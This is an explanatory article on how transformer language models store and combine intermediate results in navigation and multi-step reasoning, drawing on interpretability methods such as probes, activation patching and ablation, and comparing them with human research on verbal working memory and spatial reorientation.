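# How language models combine intermediate results in navigation, planning and multi-step reasoning

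## What counts as intermediate content, and where can a transformer keep it?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Many of the tasks people give these models, such as following a route, making a plan or linking two facts, take more than one step. The model has to work out one thing and then use it to work out another. Intermediate content is a partial result that appears in neither the question nor the answer, but that the solver needs to get from one to the other.

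Cognitive scientists have long asked how people combine intermediate results. One idea is that people combine separate cues by holding them as words in a small verbal working memory. Whether a language model does anything similar depends partly on what its architecture lets it store, and where.

### A problem with two doors

Here is a short navigation problem: "The red door is three squares east of the start. The blue door is four squares north of the start. The key is two squares north of the red door. Where is the key?" If the start is (0, 0) and coordinates are written as (east, north), the key is at (3, 2). The natural way to find it is to work out the red door's position first, which is (3, 0). The text doesn't give that position as coordinates, and it isn't the answer. The blue door, at (0, 4), is irrelevant. A solver that measures from the blue door by mistake gets (0, 6), and one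 that adds up every move in the text gets (3, 6), so a wrong answer gives some hint of what went wrong.

We learn less from a correct answer, because a solver could reach (3, 2) without ever forming (3, 0). It could carry "three east" forward and join it to "two north" only when writing the answer. To find out whether a model represents the red door's position at all, researchers have to look inside it.

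### From tokens to an answer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

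A standard layer contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that applies the same transformation to each position separately. MLPs mostly transform information and often retrieve stored facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals.

Each layer has many attention heads, which run in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the position it is updating and a key vector for every position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of information from those positions and adds it to the residual stream at the position it is updating. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is determined separately from what it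 copies.

In the door problem, a head could operate at the words "red door" in the third sentence. Its query would match the earlier "red door" well and "blue door" poorly, so it would mostly copy forward information about the red door, including "three east". An MLP in the same layer or a later one could then combine this with "two north". The architecture permits these steps, but only experiments can establish whether a trained model follows them.

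Attention in these models also runs in only one direction, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that, as a result, if two texts begin with the same tokens, a transformer's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) over that shared beginning are identical in every layer. By the time the model reaches "Where is the key?", its activations over the first sentence can no longer change. It may already have computed the red door's location there, or it may compute it at a later position in the text, but it cannot go back to the first sentence and compute it there in response to the question. If the question came first, the activations over all three statements could depend on what the model has to find.

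A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. Writing out "(3, 2)" therefore takes several passes, with each new token becoming part of the input to the next pass.

### Where the red door's position can sit

One possible location for (3, 0) is the residual stream at the current position, where the model is about to produce its next token. The stream has a good deal of room. Elhage and colleagues put its size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a single head writes to a comparatively small portion, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information by reading it in and writing out its negative. Such clearing would make sense because demand for the space is high, since a single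 MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The red door's position could also stay at an earlier token. By the full stop of the first sentence, the model has read everything it needs to compute (3, 0), and a later token can retrieve the result through attention when needed. The model could even compute (3, 2) by the end of the third sentence and simply look it up to answer the question. An experimenter who examines only the last token before the answer might then find no trace of the red door and wrongly conclude that the model never located it.

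Finally, the model can write out intermediate content, such as "The red door is at (3, 0)", before it answers. This text is called a chain of thought. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) was an early work to describe generated text as a workspace, where a model can turn a diffuse internal pattern into a single symbol, store it, and refer back to it in later operations.

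Written text also differs from activations in which layers can use it. Within one forward pass, a result that forms in layer 40 is available from layer 41 upward, at the same position and at later ones, but not to lower layers. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that in a standard transformer, information can return to the lower layers only through the token the model produces, which enters the bottom of the stack on the next pass. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, whereas the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. If a lower layer needs a result that forms higher up, the model must either compute it earlier or fail. Once the model has written "(3, 0)", every layer can use it in all the passes that follow.

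An arithmetic example shows how much depth a chain of steps can take up. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and estimated, at each layer, which words the activations disposed it to produce. The number 21 ranked first about 71 percent of the way through the layers, the next partial result, 42, about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Patching experiments (explained below) confirmed that these were the depths that mattered for the calculation. If 21 had emerged only near the final layers, too few layers would have remained to double it and add seven. Theorists have proved limits of this kind for some tasks.

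Tirosh and colleagues tried removing the restriction by training models that feed a summary of their own output distribution (the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens) back to the bottom layer along with each token. On a task that requires tracking the order of five items through a series of rearrangements, an ordinary two-layer transformer scored 3 percent at twelve steps, even after eight times the standard training. A two-layer model with the feedback channel solved every twelve-step sequence, although the summaries it learned from came from that same failing transformer. This is fairly direct evidence that lacking a path from upper to lower layers limits transformers, at least small ones. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) takes a related approach, inserting extra "thought" positions between tokens. Each position receives the preceding internal state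 as its input and produces no word. Both designs let a model send a result back through its layers without first writing it as a token, which a standard transformer can't do.

### How researchers look for a partial result

The simplest tool is a linear probe. To look for the red door's position, a researcher would generate thousands of door problems with different numbers, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and train a simple classifier to predict the position from those activations. If the classifier succeeds on new problems, the activations contain the position in a form that is easy to read off.

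In the original problem, the red door and the key are both three squares east, so a probe that finds a 3 might be reading the answer instead of the middle step. To tell these apart, a researcher could use problems in which the key is east of the red door. A more flexible classifier can also mislead, because even if the activations contain only "three" and "east", it could learn to compute a position the model never formed. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that works, along with a control task in which the researcher assigns the labels at random. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels as on the real ones provides little evidence about the model.

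Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. Some of that information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

Activation patching is one such intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives an example with three forward passes. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". On the third pass, the model runs on the Colosseum sentence again, but the experimenter replaces its activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards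 "Paris", the Eiffel Tower activation was enough to cause the shift.

For the door problem, the saved run could place the red door five squares east instead of three. If transferring an activation from that run changed the answer from (3, 2) to (5, 2), the activation would carry the distance the model uses to locate the key. Repeating the transfer across layers and positions would show where the model keeps the distance at each stage. Distinguishing a stored position of (5, 0) from just "five east" would take further tests. The researcher would also want to check that the blue door had not moved.

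Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. A researcher can set activations to zero, their average value, random values or values from other inputs. A more selective version removes only the direction w along which a probe reads a property. For an activation h, the researcher computes h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which deletes the part of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then gets the key's location wrong but still gets the blue door's location right, the deleted part probably contributed to locating the key.

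An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that removing one copy of the information may make no visible difference, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same result by another path. Similarly, when researchers patch a single position, *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but it could have been both at that position and elsewhere. Researchers also don't usually find every component that matters to a behaviour. By the survey's estimate, the components they identify together typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in it.

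A model may not use a representation in a given task even when that representation can be read from its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and set it four kinds of task. "Spanish" was readable from the model's activations at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" within what they call the J-space, a small part of the activations tied to words the model is disposed to produce. When the task was to name the language, the answer changed to "French", and when it was to name a famous author in that language, the answer changed from "García Márquez" to "Hugo". But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.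 It clearly had information about the language in these last two tasks, but it was not relying on the copy that the researchers had read and altered.

### What "symbolic" means

The word "symbolic" often comes up in discussions of partial results and has several uses. Here it means discrete, reusable and combinable by rule. A discrete representation of the red door picks out (3, 0) rather than a blend of (3, 0) and (0, 4). If it is reusable, the same representation can help locate the key, measure the distance between the doors or determine which is nearer. *Break It Down* (2023) gives a parallel case: a system represents "blue circle" compositionally if it can represent "blue" independently of "circle", and vice versa. Combination by rule means that "two squares north of" works the same way for any starting position, including positions the system has never encountered with that phrase.

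A pair of coordinates can be a symbol in this sense even if no sentence expresses it, so evidence that a model computes with symbols is not by itself evidence that it computes in language.

A transformer can hold symbols even though it works with continuous vectors. Adding together the vectors for the concepts in a text isn't enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. In the door problem, a plain sum would not preserve which door was east and which was north. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models solve this by pairing each element with a role, such as "subject" or "object", before summing. When they replaced a network's own vectors with ones built directly from such pairings, its behaviour remained largely unchanged, and they found this kind of structure in all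 seven large language models they examined. Moving "clever" from the subject's role to the object's also made a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behave as though the lawyer were the clever one.

Their most extensive analysis covered one model, GPT-OSS, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. It shows that vectors can carry symbolic structure and that a model's behaviour can depend on that structure. Their tasks did not test whether a model represents places and routes in the same way.

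## Do people need words to combine spatial cues?

The idea that people combine cues by holding them in words comes from a model of working memory and a set of experiments from the 1990s. Working memory is the limited capacity to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them, and in the model, speech has its own store. In the experiments, disoriented adults had to find a hidden object in a small room. The memory model is better established, but it doesn't require separate cues to be combined in words, so that claim depends on the experiments.

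### The multicomponent model of working memory

*Awareness as the heart of working memory*, a 2026 review by Allen, Baddeley and Hitch, describes how the model has developed since Baddeley and Hitch published it in 1974. The original version had three parts. The phonological loop stores speech-based information for a few seconds and refreshes it through rehearsal, usually silent repetition. The visuospatial sketchpad stores what things look like and where they are, and its contents also fade quickly. The central executive directs attention and controls what happens to the information in the two stores. Someone who has just heard "left at the church, then second right" could repeat the phrase, using the loop, or picture the streets, using the sketchpad.

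Much of the evidence for a separate verbal store comes from people recalling short lists of words in order. Similar-sounding words, such as "man, cap, can, map, mad", are much harder to recall than words such as "pit, day, cow, pen, sup", whereas similar meanings make little difference. This suggests that the store holds sounds more than meanings. Word length also matters. In 1975 Baddeley, Neil Thomson and Mary Buchanan found that people could recall roughly as many words as they could say in two seconds. That would fit with each word fading unless it is rehearsed in time, though later researchers have questioned whether speaking time is the cause.

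Repeating an irrelevant word such as "the", which psychologists call articulatory suppression, blocks rehearsal. People then recall fewer words, and they no longer remember short words much better than long ones. When the lists are written, similar-sounding words are also no longer much harder to recall than other words, presumably because readers need silent speech to turn print into sound.

The three parts left no obvious place for people to combine information. A reading span test, for instance, seems to require combining the contents of the stores with long-term memory. People read a series of unrelated sentences and then recall the last word of each, typically managing only three or four. In 2000 Baddeley added a fourth part, the episodic buffer, which binds information from these sources into a single episode. He and his colleagues first assumed that the central executive did the binding,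 but experiments with coloured shapes counted against this. The executive helped people keep a combination of colour and shape in mind but was not critical for linking the two.

In the 2026 version, the episodic buffer becomes the "awareness buffer", a small store that holds what the person is currently conscious of, an idea close to global workspace theories of consciousness. Allen and colleagues treat binding as largely automatic. The loop and the sketchpad operate outside awareness, and their contents enter the buffer when something makes them stand out or the person needs them. Sights, sounds, memories and bodily states such as hunger can all enter it, so the buffer can combine a colour and a location without either being put into words. The model also includes a small verbal store that depends on rehearsal, but combination happens in the buffer.

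### A room with one blue wall

In 1986 Ken Cheng let rats find food in one corner of a rectangular chamber, took them out, disoriented them and put them back to search. The chamber's shape narrowed the choice to two diagonally opposite corners, since both had, for example, a long wall to the left of a short one. The rats searched these two corners equally often, even though smells and differences in brightness marked the correct one. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke later saw the same pattern in children aged 18 to 24 months, in a white room with one blue wall. Adults in that room searched only the correct corner.

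Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, asked whether adults succeed by putting the location into words, perhaps as "left of the blue wall". If they do, keeping their language system busy should make them search like toddlers. The researchers kept it busy with verbal shadowing, in which a person repeats continuous speech aloud while listening to it.

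The first experiment tested sixteen students in a room measuring 1.92 by 1.23 metres. An experimenter hid keys in one corner, and the student turned round at least ten times with eyes closed, then opened them and pointed to a corner. Each student did this four times in each of three conditions: with one short wall blue while shadowing newspaper articles, in the same room without shadowing, and with all the walls white. Without shadowing, the students used the blue wall and were highly accurate. While shadowing, they divided their searches about equally between the correct corner and its diagonal opposite. They chose one of these two corners about as often in all three conditions, so shadowing had not affected their use of the room's shape. But while shadowing, they did not choose the correct corner reliably more often than in the all-white room.

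A second group of 16 students gave the same result in a somewhat larger room, 2.31 by 1.69 metres, even though the experimenter tapped on the blue and white walls until the students had clearly looked at both. Afterwards, 12 of the 16 said they had noticed the blue wall by the first search. Several students said they had tried to use it but couldn't.

Any demanding task might have had this effect, so another 16 students clapped along to a changing rhythm instead. They did use the wall's colour, and they chose the correct corner more often than the students who had shadowed speech. Clapping still significantly reduced correct searches compared with no side task.

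Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues argued that the rhythm task was at least as demanding as the verbal one because the two had similar effects on a separate visual search test. That test had only three groups of five students, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in difficulty.

Two further experiments examined what the shadowing students had lost. In one, 12 students shadowed speech while an experimenter hid a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or the white one. The experimenters then carried both walls out and stood them side by side. Going by the researchers' estimate of an 8 percent loss, 11 of the 12 students chose the correct wall, so they could remember a colour while shadowing. In the other, 16 shadowing students saw a toy frog go into a corner to the left or right of one wall. When the experimenters brought the walls out, the students tended to remember the side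 but chose the blue and white walls equally often. Twelve students who were not shadowing mostly chose the correct corner.

The researchers then calculated the loss they would expect if shadowing had no specific effect on joining the two cues. Shadowing reduced the use of shape alone by about 2 percent and the use of colour alone by at most 8 percent, so they expected a combined loss of about 10 percent. The actual loss was much larger. This is good evidence that the problem was not in remembering each cue, but weaker evidence that the problem was a lack of language, because joining two cues may be harder than remembering one and may therefore suffer more from any distraction.

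### From "left of the blue wall" to thought in general

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues explained their results by proposing that people and other mammals have separate mental systems for the shape of a space and for features such as colour, and that these systems exchange little information. On their account, a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" combines information from both. They argued that language can do this because every language has words for many kinds of thing, including directions, colours and objects, and a grammar that lets speakers combine these words whatever they refer to.

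Some developmental evidence fits this account. In earlier research by Hermer-Vazquez, children aged five to seven who produced phrases with "left" and "right" in a separate test did better at the reorientation task. But their success was not related to their vocabulary size, comprehension of spatial language or verbal working memory capacity. So even if learning particular phrases helps, these results give no reason to think that a larger vocabulary or more verbal working memory does.

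In a 2002 article, *The cognitive functions of language*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers extended the idea well beyond spatial cues. He proposed that the mind contains many specialised systems and that sentences of natural language, often in inner speech, combine their outputs. Thought that combines information from different domains would then depend on language. The shadowing results were an important part of his evidence, although they concern only two kinds of spatial cue.

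### Other rooms and other instructions

Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the first 1999 experiment in a room of the same size and also tested two variations. The original instructions told students only that they would "see something happening" and should try to notice it, and the shadowing trials always came first. In one variation, students knew in advance that they would have to find a hidden object, had a practice trial, and did the blocks of trials in varying orders. In the other, a separate group did a spatial task instead of shadowing. They pictured a block letter and went round its corners in their heads, saying "yes" or "no" to whether each corner was, for example, at the top or bottom.

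| Side task | People | Correct searches out of 4, no side task | Correct searches out of 4, with side task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal shadowing, original instructions | 19 | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Verbal shadowing, explicit instructions and practice | 19 | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Picturing a letter, original instructions | 16 | 3.56 | 2.06 |

A person who used only the room's shape would average 2 correct searches out of 4, or 50 percent. With the original instructions, shadowing significantly reduced correct searches from 83 to 67 percent, but the students still used the blue wall more than chance would predict. With explicit instructions and practice, shadowing had no significant effect. The spatial task reduced correct searches almost exactly to the level expected from shape alone. This was a larger reduction than shadowing caused, though the difference was borderline (p = 0.05).

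These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people need language at the moment they combine the cues. They don't show which change to the procedure helped, because the second condition changed the instructions, the practice and the order all at once. The spatial task also involved speaking, but saying "yes" and "no" requires much less language processing than repeating a newspaper article.

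Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial reorientation*, moved the task to a large square room and found that verbal shadowing did not stop adults from using a non-geometric feature, but keeping track of frequently changing directions did impair their reorientation. The room differed from the original in both size and shape, so this study alone can't separate the effects of the two.

Other studies suggest that room size matters a good deal. Ratliff and Newcombe describe an experiment in which children aged 17 to 24 months, too young to use "left" and "right" reliably, did use landmarks when the room had four times the area of the original. In their own study of adults, *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), people who were shadowing relied more on the landmark in a larger room than in a small one. Vieites, Nazareth and colleagues report in their 2015 review,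 *A new biomarker to examine the role of hippocampal function*, that room size affects animals similarly. One explanation is that the features of a larger room are further away, and animals prefer distant landmarks when they reorient. Vieites and colleagues also report that three-year-olds can use a landmark if they have explored the room beforehand.

In *Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation*, Bek, Blades and colleagues (2009) separated the demands of speech from those of vocabulary and grammar. They had people shadow either political news or strings of meaningless syllables while reorienting in a dark room with one white landmark. If combining the cues depended on vocabulary and grammar, the news should have lowered accuracy more than the syllables did. Among the 24 people in the analysis, accuracy was lower with the syllables, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.076).

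Bek and colleagues compared both conditions with a chance level of 25 percent. This is too lenient, because people who follow only the room's shape would be right 50 percent of the time. But if 24 people guessed between the two matching corners on four trials each, the t value (the distance from chance in standard errors) would typically be about 5. The actual values were 8.7 for syllables and 12.4 for news, so most people were probably using the landmark. According to a later article, *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, researchers have not consistently replicated the disruption that some studies found with verbal shadowing, and its source remains unclear.

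A more basic problem for the verbal account is that animals can also combine spatial cues. Ratliff and Newcombe list experiments in which chicks, pigeons, fish and rhesus monkeys combined a landmark with the shape of a space. Hermer-Vazquez and two colleagues responded that animals in such studies often have extensive training, whereas people solve the task within a trial or two. Given that difference, words might still help people combine cues quickly and flexibly, but the animal experiments show that combining them is possible without words.

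Reviewers still disagree about what to emphasize. Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe, in *Two Fields Are Better Than One*, point to strong similarities in how different species reorient. *Spatial representation across species* argues that people share with other animals a system that prioritizes geometry, and that people extend this system through language and maps.

### People with less spatial language

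Shadowing keeps people's language abilities busy for only a few minutes. Researchers have also studied people with limited spatial language to find out whether acquiring a language changes how people use spatial information.

The best-known case comes from Nicaragua, where a new sign language emerged among deaf children starting in the late 1970s. In 2010 Jennie Pyers and colleagues compared two groups of signers who had learned it at similar ages but about ten years apart. The second group learned a more developed form of the language, and as adults they described spatial relations more consistently. They were also better than the first group at finding a hidden object after being disoriented, and signers with more consistent spatial descriptions tended to search more accurately.

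Hyde (2010) describes a person without a complete language who was proficient with number words but had difficulty with spatial terms. The study concludes that language plays an important role in combining mental representations of space, but a single case leaves many other explanations open.

Research with children who have ordinary language skills suggests something similar. Piccardi, Palermo and colleagues (2015), in *Does Spatial Locative Comprehension Predict Landmark-Based Navigation?*, asked 81 children aged 6 to 11 to learn a path across squares on the floor by watching an adult walk it. Children who better understood terms such as "behind" and "between" did better when pictures of a fountain, a bench and a slide marked some of the squares, but not when the squares were bare. Their understanding accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in learning the marked path and 27 percent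 in recalling it five minutes later. Older children also understood more spatial terms, and the analysis tested age and language separately, so general development may explain some of the relationship. Vieites and colleagues describe an experiment that provides more direct evidence of a causal effect, in which four-year-olds reoriented better after adults taught them "left" and "right".

People with aphasia provide a different test because they learned a language and then lost much of it after brain damage. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues predicted in 1999 that people with language impairments would search more like children. But in 2010, Bek and the same three co-authors reported that people with severe aphasia could still use a landmark together with a room's shape.

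In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue much more broadly that complex thought, including symbolic thought, does not require language. Their evidence is that some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and solve reasoning problems, and that in healthy adults the brain's language areas respond little during many tasks of this kind.

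The two sets of findings are compatible. Learning to talk about left and right may teach people to notice a relation that they can later use to combine cues without words. If so, an adult who loses language would keep the skill, while someone who never learned the terms might find it harder to develop.

### Finding a route while talking

People seldom have to reorient themselves in a nearly empty room. They more often have to learn a route, which involves holding several turns in mind. In *Working memory in wayfinding*, Meilinger, Knauff and Bülthoff (2008) had 24 people learn two routes through a realistic virtual city while doing a visual, spatial or verbal side task, or none. The verbal task was to decide whether sounds were real words, and the spatial task was to say where sounds came from. According to Bek and colleagues, both tasks made the routes harder to learn, while the visual task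 had no effect. Meilinger and colleagues proposed that people store locations in both verbal and spatial form.

*Chatting While Walking Does Not Interfere with Topographical Working Memory* (Piccardi, Bocchi and colleagues, 2020) used a different method and reached a different answer. It reports three experiments with 40 students each. An examiner walked a path across some of nine squares on the floor, three of which had pictures of landmarks on them, and the student then tried to repeat it. The paths became longer until the student failed. Students repeated words aloud while they watched and while they walked, and each experiment used different words.

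Students in the first experiment remembered paths of 6.25 squares on average with no side task and 5.88 while repeating a meaningless sound, but the difference was not significant. Repeating "right, left, back and forth" did not lower the average in the second experiment (6.53 squares, against 5.86 with no side task), and neither did repeating compass directions in the third (6.63 against 6.38). But pointing to the source of sounds as the examiner walked reduced the average to between 3.7 and 4.9 squares across the experiments. Repeating words is the standard way to block rehearsal in the phonological loop, so these students do not seem to have remembered the path by silently reciting it. However, the sequences were short and the whole layout stayed in view. People may have more reason to use words on a city route, where they see the turns one after another.

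*Verbal Shadowing and Visual Interference in Spatial Memory* (Meilinger and Bülthoff, 2013) offers a clue to what words might contribute. Thirty-two adults learned the positions of seven objects in a virtual room, half of them while judging whether sounds were real words. They then imagined standing at one object, facing another, and pointed to a third. The verbal task weakened the advantage people had when the imagined direction ran along the rows or columns of the layout, but it did not affect their tendency to be most accurate from the direction they had originally faced.

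Meilinger and Bülthoff suggest that people without the side task had partly stored the layout in words, as rows and columns, although they accept that general mental load could explain the result. Both groups learned the layout to the same standard and in about the same time, so even if a verbal description helped, people didn't need it. Across the wayfinding studies, words seem to be an optional second record rather than what people use to put routes together.

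### Four predictions for a language model

The verbal account makes four predictions that researchers can test in a language model, though the human evidence supports some better than others.

If combining cues requires a word-like medium, a model that uses the red door to locate the key should hold the door's position in the part of its activations that makes it more likely to say particular words. Removing that content should stop the model from combining the two distances but still let it report each one, just as adults who were shadowing speech could still use shape or colour alone.

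The verbal store is also small, and similar items in it interfere with one another. A model with such a store should make more errors as the number of doors and keys grows, and even more when the items are alike. In people, similar sounds cause the most interference. A model that has learned only from text may instead confuse items with similar spellings, meanings or positions in the prompt, so experimenters would need to vary these separately.

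In the phonological loop, content fades unless the person rehearses it. This fits transformers less well, because a transformer's activations at earlier tokens stay available as it reads on. To test for rehearsal, researchers could stop a model from restating or recomputing a partial result and see whether it loses the result as more text goes by. An error after a long delay would not be enough to show loss, because the information might still be there even if the model failed to retrieve it.

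The remaining prediction is that a verbal side task does more harm than an equally difficult non-verbal one. A text-only model receives everything as tokens, so researchers could only approximate this contrast, for instance by comparing copying an unrelated passage with continuing a pattern of numbers. They would have to match the difficulty of the two using some third task, with far more trials than the 1999 study had for its rhythm comparison. They would also need a spatial side task, such as tracking an unrelated object on a grid. In people, spatial tasks disrupted reorientation at least as much as speech did, and the same pattern in a model would give little support to the idea that it combines places in words.

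## How does a transformer turn a series of moves into a position?

People in the wayfinding studies could learn a route without reciting it. A language model that reads directions also has to work out a position from a list of moves, and the difficulty depends on the kind of moves.

### Compass moves and turns

Compass moves are simple to combine because they can be added in any order. "Three east, two north" ends at the same spot as "two north, three east". Attention suits this kind of sum because a head that weights every move equally produces their average, which a later layer could multiply by the number of moves to get the total. A few layers could handle quite a long route this way.

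The order of moves matters when some of them are turns, because a turn changes the direction of the walks after it. Someone who starts at (0, 0) facing north, turns left and walks two squares ends at (−2, 0). If they walk first and then turn, they end at (0, 2).

Here is a route of eight moves, starting at (0, 0) and facing north: walk 2, turn right, walk 3, turn right, walk 1, turn left, walk 4, turn left. A solver that takes the moves one at a time goes to (0, 2), turns east, goes to (3, 2), turns south, goes to (3, 1), turns east again, goes to (7, 1) and turns north. Each step depends on the result of the one before it. A transformer that used one layer for each move would need eight layers for this route and a hundred layers for a hundred moves.

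A solver can also combine neighbouring moves before computing where the walker is. It represents each stretch of the route by how far forward and sideways the stretch takes the walker and which way the walker faces at the end, relative to the direction the walker faced at the start.

| Round | Moves | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | forward 2, now facing right |
| 1 | 3–4 | forward 3, now facing right |
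| 1 | 5–6 | forward 1, now facing left |
| 1 | 7–8 | forward 4, now facing left |
| 2 | 1–4 | forward 2, right 3, now facing backwards |
| 2 | 5–8 | forward 1, left 4, now facing backwards |
| 3 | 1–8 | forward 1, right 7, now facing forwards |

In the last round, the walker enters the second half of the route facing backwards, so "forward 1, left 4" counts as "back 1, right 4". Adding this to "forward 2, right 3" gives "forward 1, right 7", which puts the walker at (7, 1) relative to the start, facing north. The pairs within a round don't depend on one another, so a transformer can combine them all in the same layer. Eight moves take three rounds, and a hundred take seven.

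Taking the moves one at a time produces a series of places. Combining pairs also produces results such as "forward 1, left 4, now facing backwards", which describes the combined effect of moves 5 to 8, wherever the walker starts. A researcher who probed a model only for places would miss such results.

This problem also has a shortcut. The walker's heading depends only on how many turns they have made each way, so a solver could count the turns before each walk, convert every walk into a compass move and add up the results. The four walks become 2 north, 3 east, 1 south and 4 east, which again gives (7, 1). The number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the route, although the solver has to count turns in cycles of four. Theorists believe some other tracking problems, such as following five objects through a series of shuffles, have no shortcut that works at every length with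 a fixed number of layers.

### Which method do trained models learn?

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied shuffles because their order matters and because a wide class of tracking problems can be converted into shuffles of five objects. They trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million sequences of 100 shuffles, with either three or five objects. After every shuffle, the model had to give the current arrangement.

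The researchers then ran two tests to find out which method the models used. In one, they trained a linear probe at each layer to read off the current arrangement. The number of shuffles the probe could follow should grow by one with each layer if the model handled one shuffle per layer, and double with each layer if the model combined pairs.

In the other test, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the final arrangement. Then, at a chosen layer, they restored the original activations over an opening stretch of the sequence. If the original answer came back, the later layers were still using that stretch. When a model combines pairs, information about the first shuffle reaches twice as far along the sequence with each layer, so the stretch they have to restore also doubles with each layer.

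The results of both tests matched the doubling pattern. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model worked through the shuffles one at a time or relied entirely on the fixed-depth shortcut that exists for three objects.

Some models did use a partial shortcut. Every shuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of two-object swaps, so a model can compute whether the whole sequence is even or odd by counting the odd shuffles. The answer rules out half the possible arrangements. In these models, some early attention heads focused on the odd shuffles, and a probe could read "even" or "odd" well before it could read the arrangement. The models then determined the exact arrangement by combining pairs. Models that only combined pairs generally did better on longer sequences, though both kinds failed abruptly at some length, usually close to the length they had trained on.

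Small differences in training could decide which method a model learned. Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text tended to use pairs alone, while those starting from scratch tended to count odd shuffles first. GPT-2 models split about evenly whether or not they had trained on text before. Sometimes two models learned different methods even though only the order of their training examples differed.

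Li and colleagues caution that a model could show these patterns without following the matching method exactly. Their set-up also favoured combining shuffles in pairs, because the Pythia model they used most has only 12 layers and could not have processed 100 shuffles at one per layer. Their results are good evidence that training can produce pairwise combination when a model needs it, but weaker evidence about how a model with many more layers would follow a route of six moves.

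Training also gave these models the correct arrangement after every shuffle, whereas ordinary text rarely includes a person's location after every turn. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers rapidly lose the ability to track shuffles when their training text includes the arrangement less often.

### A map of sixteen places

Shuffles have no geometry, so they can't show whether a model represents places. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained models on walks around four-by-four grids of places, then looked inside them for a cognitive map, a representation of places and their relations that supports new routes. The models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. A walk looked like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", where the two-letter codes name places. Every grid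 had new random names, so the models could not memorise where anything was.

One model trained on random walks of 120 steps learned to predict each next direction and place. If a walk goes north, west, south and then east, the model has to work out that the walk has returned to its start in order to name the place it reaches. Because every move is in a compass direction, the model can find a position by adding up the moves, and its main difficulty is connecting positions to names.

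The random-walk model was 100 percent accurate at completing routes that visited every place and returned to the start. On larger, five-by-five grids, which it had not been trained on, it predicted the next step correctly 98.3 percent of the time.

The model's accuracy on a single step was 100 percent after two or three steps of the walk, fell to 71 percent at around 11 steps, and recovered to over 96 percent beyond 30. Early on, the model also tended to go straight back the way it had come, but this tendency later almost disappeared. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model starts with the simple rule of going back, which is always possible, and switches to a map once it has seen enough of the grid.

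That is plausible, but the early preference was slight. At 0.114 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), it made going back only about 12 percent more likely than a typical alternative. Eleven steps also reveal little about where the grid's edges are, so part of the dip may come from missing information rather than a change of method.

The internal evidence for a map is stronger. The researchers trained linear probes to read each place's coordinates from the activations at its name. In layer 1 the probe had an R² of 0.15, so it accounted for 15 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. By layer 8 the R² had risen to about 0.93. The probe read east–west and north–south position along almost perpendicular directions in the activations, so the model kept the two coordinates largely separate. In the last two layers, the activations grouped places by the moves available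 from them, which is closer to what the model needs to choose a next step. Corners, edges and the centre formed separate groups.

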